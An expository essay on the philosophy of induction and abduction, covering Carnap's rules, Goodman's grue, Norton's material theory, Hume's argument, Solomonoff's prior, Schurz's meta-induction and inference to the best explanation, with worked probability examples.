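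The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past, since it gives past and future observations the same standing. Exchangeability is a substantial assumption. Suppose an antibiotic cures ten patients and then fails to cure the next ten. A doctor who treats the twenty cases as exchangeable and uses Laplace's rule gives the next patient an even chance of being cured, just as if cures and failures had alternated. A sensible doctor would suspect that the bacteria had become resistant.

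Exchangeability also does not ensure that anyone learns from experience. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair treats its tosses as exchangeable, but after a thousand heads still gives the next toss a probability of one half of landing heads. Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning show that if every possible future is equally probable, learning algorithms do no better on average than guessing.

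The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a formula for a whole family of rules that lie between ignoring the evidence and following it completely. If there are *t* possible types of outcome, and *N*ᵢ of the *N* outcomes so far were of type *i*, the probability that the next will be of type *i* is

(Nᵢ + k) / (N + kt),

where *k* is any positive number. With two types and *k* = 1, this is Laplace's rule. In effect, *k* is a number of imaginary earlier observations of each type, which the real ones have to outweigh. After four successes in four trials with two possible outcomes, *k* = 1 gives 5/6, or 0.83, for another success, while *k* = 10 gives 14/24, or 0.58. A tiny *k* gives nearly 1, and an enormous one gives hardly more than one half. After 400 successes in 400 trials the first two values of *k* give 0.998 and 0.976, so the choice matters most when evidence is scarce, which is when a doctor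 with a new disease needs the answer.

The probability calculus does not determine the value of *k* or *t*, so the answer depends on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. If each of the four trials had three possible outcomes instead of two, *k* = 1 would give 5/7, or 0.71.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much turns on that division. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and because the examination took place before 2030, every one of them is also grue. Now apply enumerative induction to each description:

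All observed emeralds are green. So the first emerald examined after 2030 will be green.

All observed emeralds are grue. So the first emerald examined after 2030 will be grue.

A grue emerald first examined after 2030 is blue, so the predictions conflict, even though the arguments have the same form and rest on the same emeralds. Formulas for probability have the same problem. After 100 green emeralds, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.99 that the next will be green. Applied to "grue", it gives the same probability that the next will be blue, if it is first examined after 2030. No emerald can be both, so the rule contradicts itself if we apply it to every predicate. We could also define endless variants of "grue" with other dates and colours.

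The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains why banning predicates whose definitions mention a particular time does not solve the problem. Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined before then and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before 2030 and bleen". For them, the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or definition can tell us which to use. Exchangeability does not settle the choice either, because someone who treats the order of green and blue stones as irrelevant across 2030 generally cannot do the same for grue and bleen stones.

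Goodman concluded that a rule of induction cannot depend only on the form of the argument. He argued that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. New terms can inherit entrenchment from older ones. If two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates should be preferred. This account describes what people do fairly well, but it gives no reason to think that a community with a long habit of predicting in terms of "grue" would be wrong more often than we are.

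Another reply is that "green" picks out a natural kind, a grouping that does not depend on human choices, and "grue" does not. W. V. Quine, quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), thought our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, and that science later improves on it. That would explain why our first inductions succeed as often as they do, but not why they should go on succeeding after 2030. Until then, people who expect green emeralds and people who expect grue ones expect the same thing, so selection cannot have favoured the first group over the second.

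Norton has a more general objection. Philosophers commonly define natural kinds as the kinds that support induction, and on that definition the rule "generalise only about natural kinds" means "generalise only where generalising works". The restriction is also too weak. A perfect cube is as natural a shape as any, and a grain of table salt may have that shape, but chemists don't infer that every salt crystal is a cube, because salt can form octahedra in the presence of urea.

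### Norton's material theory

Norton responds by giving up the search for a universal rule. According to his material theory of induction, an inductive inference is good because of a fact about its subject matter. In the 2003 paper that introduced the theory, Norton compared two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. This answers Mill's question, at least for these cases, since a few samples are enough where such a fact holds, but thousands may not be enough where it doesn't.

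His most detailed example is Marie Curie's work on radium. She processed several tons of ore residue and carried out several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram. In her 1903 dissertation she reported in a few sentences that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. Ernest Rutherford soon repeated this as a fact about radium salts in general, although hardly any crystals existed.

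Chemists could be so confident because crystallographers had spent a century finding out which properties of crystals carry over from one sample to another. Individual crystals of a substance differ in shape, but they generally belong to the same crystallographic system, a classification based on the lengths and angles of a crystal's axes. Around 1800 René Just Haüy held that this was true of every substance. With that premise, one sample would prove deductively which system all crystals of the substance belong to. But some substances crystallise in more than one way, as carbon does in graphite and diamond, so the principle holds only generally and the inference remains inductive. Norton therefore rejects the suggestion that he is a deductivist who has merely supplied an unstated premise.

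Curie also reduced the risk by describing radium chloride as resembling barium chloride. Radium and barium are chemically so similar that if radium chloride had a second crystal form, barium chloride would probably have one too, and the comparison would still hold. Norton advises controlling inductive risk by learning more about the subject, as the crystallographers did. The same advice helps the doctor with the reference class problem. A patient's chance of bacterial meningitis depends on vaccination and weakened immunity but not on the day of the week the patient was born, so the doctor should look for statistics that take account of immunity and can ignore the day of birth.

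The theory seems to deal with "grue" as well. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and nothing in chemistry connects those traces with the year 2030. But chemists know this only by induction, and on Norton's theory that induction needs a further fact to license it. John Worrall and Tom Kelly both pressed this objection in 2010. Kelly imagined the moment before anyone made a first induction, when people know only what they have observed and what follows from it deductively. That includes no general fact that could license a step beyond it. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn added in 2020 that the licensing facts would have to become more and more general, with no satisfactory place to stop.

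Norton replies that a general fact can license an induction whether or not anyone yet knows it. Investigators can adopt it as a provisional hypothesis, use it, and then look for evidence for it, abandoning the inference if they find none. He also denies that support always runs from the general to the particular. Physicists' evidence for the conservation of energy came from falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and what they learned in each field supported their conclusions in the others. Some of this support is circular, but Norton argues that a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined.

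This is a convincing account of how a mature science supports its claims, and it avoids an endless regress of ever more general facts. It does less well against "grue". A community that spoke of grue could adopt the provisional hypothesis that chromium makes emeralds grue, and every observation before 2030 would agree with it and with a chemistry rewritten to match. Norton can reply that the tie is temporary, since the first emerald examined after that date will break it. But anyone who has to act on a prediction before then cannot wait for that emerald. If they appeal to how such ties have always been resolved in the past, they are relying on the kind of inference that Hume said nobody could justify without circular reasoning.

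## Whether induction can be justified

Hume set out the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in his *Enquiry* of 1748. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Hume never doubted that people reason this way, or that they usually do well by it. He wanted to know what argument takes them from the loaves they have eaten to the one they have not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his case that there is no such argument, in roughly these steps:

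1. Every argument is either demonstrative, relying on reasoning alone, or probable, relying on experience.
2. The inference about the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones (the uniformity principle).
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody could deny without contradiction.
4. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, because the course of nature might change.
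5. So no demonstrative argument establishes the principle.
6. Any probable argument for the principle presupposes the principle.
7. No argument may presuppose its own conclusion.
8. So no probable argument establishes the principle either.
9. So nothing establishes it, and no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next one.
10. An inference with no such chain behind it is unjustified.
11. So the inference about the next loaf is unjustified.

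Hume thought that we make inductive inferences out of habit. Someone who has often seen flame and heat together cannot help expecting heat on seeing a flame. Some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, think Hume was describing human psychology and stopped at step 9. Most philosophers have read him as arguing for step 11, and anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion must reject an earlier step.

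Immanuel Kant rejected step 3. He held that reason alone can establish some substantial truths about the world, including some about causation. But even if every event must have a cause, the cause at work in past loaves may not be at work in the next one. A. J. Ayer rejected step 10 because he thought reasoning inductively is part of what "rational" means. Gerhard Schurz objects in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) that no definition can make predictions come true. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to rely on the uniformity principle without any argument for it, but believers in a clairvoyant could claim a similar entitlement.

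The principle in step 2 is also vague about which patterns will continue. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on every future birthday. Norton's material theory replaces the principle with a separate fact for each subject, which turns Hume's circle into a regress.

### Induction in its own defence

The obvious argument for induction is that most past inductive inferences have succeeded, so most inductive inferences succeed. Like the attempted proof of modus ponens, this argument uses the rule it is meant to support, though its conclusion is not among its premises. Philosophers call such arguments rule-circular, and some of them reject step 7 for arguments of this kind. James Van Cleve argued that people can reach justified conclusions with a reliable rule before they know that it is reliable.

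Wesley Salmon showed how little an inductive justification of induction achieves by giving a parallel argument for counter-induction, the rule of predicting the opposite of what has mostly happened. Most counter-inductive inferences have failed, so, by counter-induction, most of them will succeed. This argument has a true premise and the same structure as the inductive justification. David Papineau accepts that the inductive justification cannot persuade a sceptic, and values it only as a check that our beliefs about induction fit together.

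Counter-induction can also succeed. A simple inductive rule for a series of 0s and 1s predicts whichever has been more common so far, and predicts 1 at the start or after a tie. On the series 0, 1, 0, 1, … this rule is wrong every time, as Schurz points out, and the opposite rule is right every time. A cleverer inductive reasoner would notice the alternation, but somebody could construct another series on which that reasoner fails too.

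Donald Williams (1947) and later David Stove argued that the usual reasoning from a sample to its population already justifies induction. They combined a theorem, that most large samples closely match their populations, with the statistical syllogism, which concludes that a given sample probably does too. This argument seems to need no assumption about nature. But Ian Hacking explained that it confuses two senses of "probably", since a rule can be right for most samples without being credible for the one in hand.

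Suppose that 99 of every 100 urns in a warehouse are half white and the other is 70% white. Someone picks an urn at random, draws 100 balls from it, replacing each one, and gets 62 white. The usual margin of error runs from about 52% to 72%, which includes 70% but not 50%. Yet by Bayes's rule the chance that the urn is 70% white is only about 4%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true proportion about 95% of the time, but this one very probably does not. To work that out, we need a prior, which here is the proportion of each kind of urn in the warehouse.

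### Counting the possible futures

A result from machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorem, gives Hume's argument a modern form. Suppose a drug will either work or fail in each of five patients, which allows 2⁵ = 32 patterns of results, and it has worked in the first three. Four patterns fit this evidence: the drug works in both remaining patients, only in the fourth, only in the fifth, or in neither. It works in the fourth patient in two of these patterns and fails in the other two, and the same is true of the fifth. Any prediction about the fourth patient, whatever rule produced it, is therefore right in exactly half of these patterns.

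Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the general case in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If we have observed *m* of *n* cases, each with *k* possible values, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ patterns fit the evidence. For any unseen case, each of the *k* values occurs in an equal share of these patterns. More evidence does not change this. After 999 successes in a series of 1,000 patients, two patterns remain, one with a success for the last patient and one with a failure.

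Ebtekar and colleagues use an imaginary population to answer the objection that experience, or evolution, has taught us which patterns to expect. Each creature is born with a fixed answer to every question it might meet. Each day brings a new question, and the creatures that answer wrongly die. If the questions are yes-or-no and the population starts with every possible set of answers in equal numbers, half of the remaining creatures die each day. Selection removes creatures that gave wrong answers in the past, but the survivors' answers to new questions are as varied as ever. The same argument applies to learning which learning methods work, since that is also a learning problem.

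The theorem shows that a forecaster has to favour some patterns over others to do better than guessing. It doesn't show that we should regard all patterns as equally probable, which would be a strong assumption. With 100 patients, that assumption gives a probability of about 96% that the drug works in between 40 and 60 of them. A doctor who had no idea whether the drug worked would hardly be that sure.

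### The assumption in the prior

A reasoner who does make that assumption gives each of the 32 patterns a prior of 1/32. By Bayes's rule, three successes then raise the probability that the drug works in all five patients to 1/4, eight times its prior. The hypothesis that it works only in the first three rises just as much. The general claim has become more probable, but the probability of success in the fourth patient is still one half. A reasoner who treats every success rate as equally probable, as Laplace did, puts it at 4/5 after the same three results.

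Both reasoners follow the probability calculus, which does not determine which prior they should have. Colin Howson concluded that inductive reasoning, like deductive reasoning, is justified relative to its premises. Conditioning gives what the prior and the evidence together imply, and the prior contains the inductive assumption. A doctor who bases the prior for meningitis on last year's admissions has already assumed that this year's patients will resemble last year's.

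This is a modest solution, because Hume's question was about that assumption. Bayesians sometimes add that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. This is true in the long run for priors that treat the observations as exchangeable and rule nothing out, but after any finite amount of evidence some of these priors will hardly have changed. Carnap's formula with *k* set at a million still gives about a 50% probability of another success after 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials.

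### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to rest on as few assumptions as possible. It is defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program, whose program is chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a sequence of 0s and 1s is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of *L* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so sequences that a short program can produce get most of the probability. To predict the next bit, we compare the probabilities of the two possible continuations.

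Two results support the claim that this prior is universal. If any computable process generates the data, even one that involves chance, the prior's predictions converge with probability 1 to the correct probabilities. The prior also predicts every sequence nearly as well as any computable method does. To measure this, give each prediction a penalty of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is 0 if the prediction was certain and correct, and 1 bit if it gave the outcome a probability of 1/2. Solomonoff's prior is in effect a weighted mixture of all the computable methods. If a method has weight *w*, the mixture gives any data at least *w* times the probability that the method gives it, so the mixture's total penalty exceeds the method's by at most log₂(1/*w*). For a method with a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits, even over a million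 predictions.

No computer can make these predictions exactly, for a reason that goes back to an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable method, a computer can generate a sequence in which each bit is one to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. The method never learns this sequence, so no computable method can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the restriction to computable processes is an assumption about nature, and a hard one to assess.

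A further difficulty is that the length of the shortest program for a sequence depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders cite the invariance theorem, which says that any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translating program, so the lengths differ by at most a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights in the mixture, and so to choosing a prior. For sequences of any fixed length, some universal machine gives almost any distribution we want, so one machine can make success in the fourth patient nearly certain while another makes failure nearly certain. Their predictions will eventually agree if a computable process generates the data, but not necessarily by the fourth patient.

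Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They propose to measure the length of a program given all the information we already have. An algorithm can then beat Solomonoff's method only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. This gives us a reason to ignore methods that nobody could write down or find, but no reason to expect that any method within our reach will succeed.

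### Reichenbach's vindication

In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody could prove induction reliable, and tried to prove instead that it will succeed if any method can. His version of induction was the straight rule: if a fraction *f* of the observed cases were B, estimate that the long-run frequency of B is *f*, and correct the estimate as more cases come in. If the frequency settles down to a limit, the rule's estimates must eventually come and stay as close to that limit as we like. If it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find. Reichenbach compared the inductive reasoner to a fisherman who does not know whether the sea holds any fish but still does better to take his net.

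The argument is valid, but "eventually" could be any length of time. A drug that has cured all of its first 1,000 patients could still have a long-run success rate of zero, and the argument puts no limit on how far the current estimate is from the truth.

Infinitely many other rules pass the same test. Consider a rule that estimates 5% for the first million cases, whatever happens, and then follows the straight rule. It finds the limit whenever the straight rule does. We could replace 5% with any other figure, so if long-run convergence were enough to justify an estimate, every estimate anyone might make today would be justified. Salmon pressed this objection in 1957.

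Reichenbach's goal is also too narrow, as Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. A series may have no limiting frequency and still be easy to predict. An example is the series of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, doubling each time. The frequency of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every term. We also cannot rule out in advance a clairvoyant who foresees every toss of a coin. Reichenbach replied that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's success and infer that it would continue. He did not work out whether a reasoner who did this would predict as well as the clairvoyant.

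### Weighing methods by their record

Schurz has developed this idea since 2004 with the help of theorems from machine learning. He distinguishes object-induction, which projects patterns in events, from meta-induction, which uses the past success of prediction methods to decide how far to follow each one. In each round of his prediction game, every method in a pool predicts the next event, represented by a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The pool can contain any method, including statistical models, experts, horoscopes and clairvoyants. The meta-inductivist sees the methods' predictions and past records before making a prediction. After the event, each prediction, including the meta-inductivist's, receives a loss between 0 and 1, for example its distance from the event.

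The simplest strategy is to copy whichever method has the best record, but this can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and each outcome is the opposite of what the copied method predicts. The meta-inductivist is then wrong in every round, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. Schurz's realistic example is a stock market bubble, in which the tip with the best record attracts so many buyers that the price collapses.

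The remedy is to hedge by taking a weighted average of the methods' predictions. Each of the *m* methods starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the meta-inductivist multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × loss), where loss is the method's loss in that round and the positive number η sets how fast the weights respond. Methods with small losses therefore come to dominate the average.

We can follow the total weight to see how this limits the damage. The total is never less than the best method's own weight, which after *n* rounds is e^(−η × the best method's total loss). But whenever the meta-inductivist loses heavily, the methods that carry most of the weight must be losing too, so the total shrinks. More exactly, if the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the separate losses, the total after *n* rounds is at most m × e^(−η × the meta-inductivist's total loss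 + nη²/8). Putting the two limits together gives

meta-inductivist's total loss − best method's total loss ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

The first term is the price of starting with no idea which method is best, and it is large if the weights respond slowly. The second is the price of responding to what may be luck, and it is large if they respond fast. If we know in advance that there will be *n* rounds, the best choice is η = √(8 ln m / n), which makes the two terms equal. Dividing by *n* then gives the bound on the average loss per round:

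average loss ≤ best method's average loss + √(ln m / 2n).

For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and each term is about 17, so the meta-inductivist loses at most 34 more points than the best method, or 0.034 per round. If the best method's average loss is 0.20, the meta-inductivist's is at most 0.234. The margin is 0.059 with a thousand methods over the same 1,000 rounds, and 0.001 with ten methods over a million rounds. If the length of the game isn't known in advance, η has to fall over time, and Schurz's bound is 1.77 × √(ln m / n), or about 0.085 for ten methods and 1,000 rounds. He reports that in realistic tests the loss has averaged about 5% of the worst case.

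The proof assumes nothing about the events, which may be random, chaotic or chosen by an enemy. It also avoids Reichenbach's problem with rival rules. Sterkenburg points out that infinitely many strategies match the best method in the long run, including some that predict nonsense for the first million rounds. The limit on short-run losses excludes these nonsensical strategies.

The result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If we average over all possible sequences of 0s and 1s and measure loss by distance, neither the meta-inductivist nor any other method that cannot see the future does better than guessing. In almost all of these sequences, the best method in the pool is hardly better than guessing, so keeping up with it helps little. The bound is useful in the sequences where some method in the pool does well.

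A forecaster who has to answer yes or no cannot hedge alone, because hedging requires predictions that can lie between the possible events. Choosing at random, with chances that match the weights, works only if events do not depend on the choice. Schurz instead proposes a group of meta-inductivists who divide their answers in proportion to the weights and share the results. If the methods that predict "yes" have 60% of the weight, six out of ten members say yes. The guarantee then applies to the group's average, with a small allowance for rounding.

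### From methods back to events

In the theorem, ordinary induction is just one of the methods in the pool. Schurz defends it by observing that inductive methods have so far predicted much better than the non-inductive methods available to us. Since there is a mathematical justification for favouring methods that have succeeded in the past, he concludes that we are justified in continuing to favour induction. He argues that this avoids Hume's circle because the observation concerns only the past and the theorem does not rely on induction.

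Sterkenburg thinks the argument needs a stronger observation, that induction has beaten its rivals by a wide margin. Suppose induction has lost ten points fewer than each of nine rivals. With η at 0.136, it has almost four times the weight of any one of them but only 30% of the total, so if the nine agree with one another, the meta-inductivist will mostly follow them. With a lead of 30 points, induction has 87% of the weight. A wide margin is plausible if "induction" means the scientific method and the rivals are horoscopes and demagogues, as Sterkenburg proposes, though nobody has recorded the results round by round.

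He also objects that the argument justifies induction only for now. If induction began to fail tomorrow, the weights would shift and the meta-inductivist would stop following it. So the argument supports induction's current prediction, or perhaps its next few if its lead is large, but not a policy of always reasoning inductively. Sterkenburg still considers this an important result, since people have to decide now whether to trust science. He also worried that the pool keeps growing as people invent new methods. Schurz answers that a version of the theorem still holds if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

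Leah Henderson, another philosopher of science, denies that the argument justifies even the current use of induction. The meta-inductivist's prediction may now be close to the inductive one, but that closeness does not justify induction, just as a coin toss that happens to agree with a careful calculation does not justify deciding by coin toss. Meta-induction is justified because it exploits whatever method succeeds, whereas induction succeeds, when it does, because the world is regular in some respect. The theorem gives no reason to believe in that regularity. This seems right as an objection to the claim that Schurz has justified induction as a method. It matters less to someone who has to act today, because a meta-inductivist who gives induction almost all the weight will make nearly the same prediction and can cite the theorem for it.

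In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) replies to Sterkenburg, accepting that the justification depends on present evidence but saying that the same is true of every scientific theory. He takes more seriously the objection that it covers only the next event, and he extends the prediction game to meet it. Methods can also compete to predict distant events, or past events that nobody used in designing them, such as the dates of ice ages. They can be tested on sequences with the same frequencies in a different order. If the weighted probabilities are nearly the same whatever the order, across many such games and with a varied enough pool of methods, they are approximately exchangeable. Schurz argues that a person who has to act on some probabilities should then adopt these, along with the belief that the pattern holds beyond the next case.

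But a method that has always agreed with induction and will depart from it tomorrow, as a forecaster who thinks in terms of "grue" would do in 2030, has the same record as induction and so gets the same weight. Schurz assumes that methods use only ordinary predicates such as "green", and he argues that contrived methods become too complicated to keep in the pool as the number of tests grows. Their complexity is a good reason not to spend effort on them, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. If one stays in the pool, the theorem limits the resulting loss, because the weights begin to shift as soon as either it or induction fails.

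Schurz also concedes that meta-induction cannot by itself support strong generalisations, such as "All salt dissolves in water" taken as a claim about all time. He thinks that it can support weak ones, such as "All ravens are black" taken as a claim about the next thousand years or so. No track record can distinguish a law that holds for ever from one that holds only for as long as anyone can test it. To get from a weak generalisation to a strong one, scientists have to argue that a law of nature best explains the regularity, which is an abduction.

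### Reliable or merely unbeaten

The theorem about meta-induction shows that it is optimal, meaning that it does about as well as the best available method, but not that it is reliable. If all ten methods in the pool do no better than a coin toss, with an average loss of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that the meta-inductivist's average loss will not exceed 0.534. Schurz accepts that in such a world a sensible person might follow the best method and still suspend judgement on whether its predictions are true.

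We can prove that a method is optimal without assuming anything about the world, because optimality is a comparison between methods that all face the same events. A method's reliability depends on what the world is like, so Hume's argument still applies to it. We can estimate reliability from a method's record, and Schurz regards such estimates as justified by meta-induction, but only relative to the evidence so far.

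The doctor choosing between two diagnostic rules may only need to know that neither beats a weighted combination of the two by more than a small margin. That margin is an average over many patients, and for two rules the theorem allows about 19 extra points of loss in 1,000 rounds, which could include some deaths. But to decide whether a 31% chance of meningitis is high enough to start treatment, the doctor needs the 31% to be roughly right. The theorem doesn't ensure this, since it would hold even if every figure in the pool were wrong.

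## Abduction: inferring what would explain the evidence

The meta-inductivist does about as well as the best method in the pool but cannot add a better one. People reasoning from evidence to its explanation have a similar problem, since they can choose only among explanations somebody has thought of.

### Suspecting and accepting

Peirce set out the logic of abduction in his Harvard lectures of 1903, roughly as follows:

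1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Peirce's schema for abduction supports only a weak conclusion, that there is reason to suspect a hypothesis is true. Influenza, malaria and meningitis would each explain a fever, so a doctor whose patient has a fever has reason to suspect all three. Peirce thought that abduction supplies hypotheses and that induction then tests them. Inference to the best explanation goes further, to accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Cabrera (2023), in *Inference to the Best Explanation – An Overview*, points out that Peirce's schema does not even involve comparing rival hypotheses.

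The schema also doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. Harry Frankfurt observed in 1958 that A already appears in the second step, so the reasoner must have thought of A before the schema applies. The schema still helps people decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

People can also disagree about whether a fact needs explaining. Evelyn Adams won the New Jersey lottery in 1985 and again in 1986. Some people would attribute this to a hidden cause and others to coincidence. Improbability alone does not show that a fact needs explaining, because any particular lottery winner was unlikely to win. Cabrera doubts that there is a general test and suggests that people learn with practice to recognise facts that need explaining.

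### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was straying from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory of gravitation. The theory might have been false, but it had succeeded for well over a century. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France independently proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course and worked out where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune on the first night.

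Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, and in 1859 he reported that the point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was shifting faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. He again inferred unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun, and it became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses for decades but never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, accounts for Mercury's orbit without extra matter.

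Le Verrier had at least as good a case for Vulcan as for Neptune, since he could now cite Neptune as a precedent. The cases differed because gravity so close to the Sun departs measurably from Newton's theory, which he had no way of knowing. This fits Norton's view that facts about the subject decide whether an inference is good. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he adds that scientists usually have to work hard to eliminate rival explanations. Hugo von Seeliger had suggested that the dust around the Sun might supply the missing pull on Mercury. According to Norton, if there had been enough dust, the elegance of Einstein's theory would not have saved it. He thinks philosophers' everyday examples hide this difficulty because nobody seriously considers the rival explanations, such as a trained monkey on snowshoes having made a set of snowshoe tracks.

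### Three rules

Igor Douven, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction, compares three ways of stating inference to the best explanation:

- The plain rule: infer that the best available explanation is true.
- The good-enough rule: infer this only if that explanation is also good enough.
- The closeness rule: if one available explanation is better than all the others, infer that it is closer to the truth than they are.

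Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton proposed versions of the good-enough rule, and Theo Kuipers proposed the closeness rule. All three rules depend on a ranking of explanations. Philosophers usually base this ranking on simplicity, generality and agreement with established theories, but they have no accepted way to weigh these criteria against one another.

Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". The plain rule is reliable only if the true explanation is usually on the list, and van Fraassen saw no reason to think people are good at putting it there. Kyle Stanford (2006) added a historical argument, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when nobody had yet thought of a better one that the same evidence also supported. Nineteenth-century theories of heredity are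 among his main examples. The plain rule also fails for Mercury, since nobody in 1859 could have put general relativity on the list.

The good-enough rule stops a doctor who has thought of only two diagnoses from accepting either if each would explain just one of three symptoms. It would not have stopped Le Verrier, because a planet of the right mass in the right place would have explained the whole discrepancy and agreed with the best theory of the day. A known explanation can seem good enough even when nobody has thought of the correct one.

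The closeness rule avoids the objection as van Fraassen stated it, because its conclusion compares only the explanations on the list. But the ranking may be wrong. Some astronomers suspected that Newton's law needed a small correction. Most thought unseen matter was a better explanation, but the correction was closer to the truth. The conclusion is also less useful, because a doctor who knows only that meningitis is closer to the truth than influenza or migraine still does not know how probable meningitis is.

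Adding "none of the above" guarantees that the list contains a true hypothesis, but nobody can say how well that option explains the evidence, because it makes no definite predictions. In 1859 it would have meant that something other than Vulcan, dust or a corrected law was disturbing Mercury. This was true but gave astronomers nothing to calculate or look for, so they would have ranked it last, if they could have ranked it at all. Bayes's rule runs into the same problem because it requires the probability of the evidence if every listed hypothesis is false. A doctor can sometimes estimate this by counting how many patients without meningitis had the three symptoms, whatever their illness, but an astronomer has only one solar system and no similar cases to count.

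Lipton and Stathis Psillos denied that the list is likely to be so bad. They argued that background knowledge excludes most possible explanations before the comparison starts, leaving only serious candidates. But background knowledge can also exclude the truth. Cabrera gives the example of Einstein's 1905 proposal that light consists of particles, which most physicists rejected for about twenty years because the evidence that light is a wave seemed overwhelming. Cabrera replies that anyone who distrusts background knowledge altogether must distrust every kind of scientific inference. That is correct, but Stanford's argument requires only that background knowledge be wrong or incomplete fairly often.

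*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén 2017) criticises two further replies. According to Lipton, people can rank explanations well only if they are also generally able to think of true ones, so van Fraassen cannot consistently grant the first ability and deny the second. But the case of Mercury shows how people can have the first without the second. Newton's theory was accurate enough for astronomers to rank explanations of Uranus's orbit correctly, yet it left them without the true explanation of Mercury's. Jonah Schupbach replied that inference to the best explanation may be a good form of inference even when the list of candidate explanations is bad, just as a valid argument remains valid when a premise is false. This defends the form of inference, but anyone who wants a true conclusion still needs some assurance about the list.

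### A bonus for explanation

Van Fraassen also thought that better explanations tend to be less probable. "Meningitis caused by meningococcus" would explain a patient's rash in addition to the stiff neck, but it cannot be more probable than "meningitis", since it can be false in more ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers that this is obvious only when one hypothesis adds detail to another. Influenza and meningitis are separate hypotheses, and one of them may be both the better explanation and the more probable.

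If explanation is a guide to truth, it might deserve some weight of its own when people revise their probabilities. Van Fraassen sketched a rule of this kind to attack it, and Douven later made it precise and defended it. The rule works like Bayes's rule, except that we add a fixed bonus to P(E | H) × P(H) for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence before dividing by the new total.

Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, illustrates the bonus rule with an urn of three balls. Either two are violet and one is green, or two are green and one is violet, and the two possibilities are equally probable. Someone draws a violet ball. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the urn is mostly violet rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With a bonus of 1/6 it becomes

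(2/3 × 1/2 + 1/6) / (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

Van Fraassen objected that anyone who follows such a rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens. In the urn case, a bookmaker can arrange one as follows:

1. Before the draw, the bettor sells the bookmaker two tickets for £80 each. One pays £120 if the urn is mostly violet, but if the ball drawn is green the sale is cancelled and the £80 returned. The other pays £120 if the urn is mostly green, and a violet ball cancels it.
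2. Both prices seem fair. If the ball is violet, the probability that the urn is mostly violet is 2/3 by the bettor's present figures, and 2/3 of £120 is £80. The same holds for green.
3. Suppose the ball is violet. The second sale is cancelled. The bettor now applies the bonus rule, puts the probability that the urn is mostly violet at 3/4, and so regards £90 as a fair price for the first ticket.
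4. The bettor buys the ticket back for £90, having sold it for £80, and is £10 poorer whatever the urn contains. If the ball is green, the same thing happens with the other ticket.

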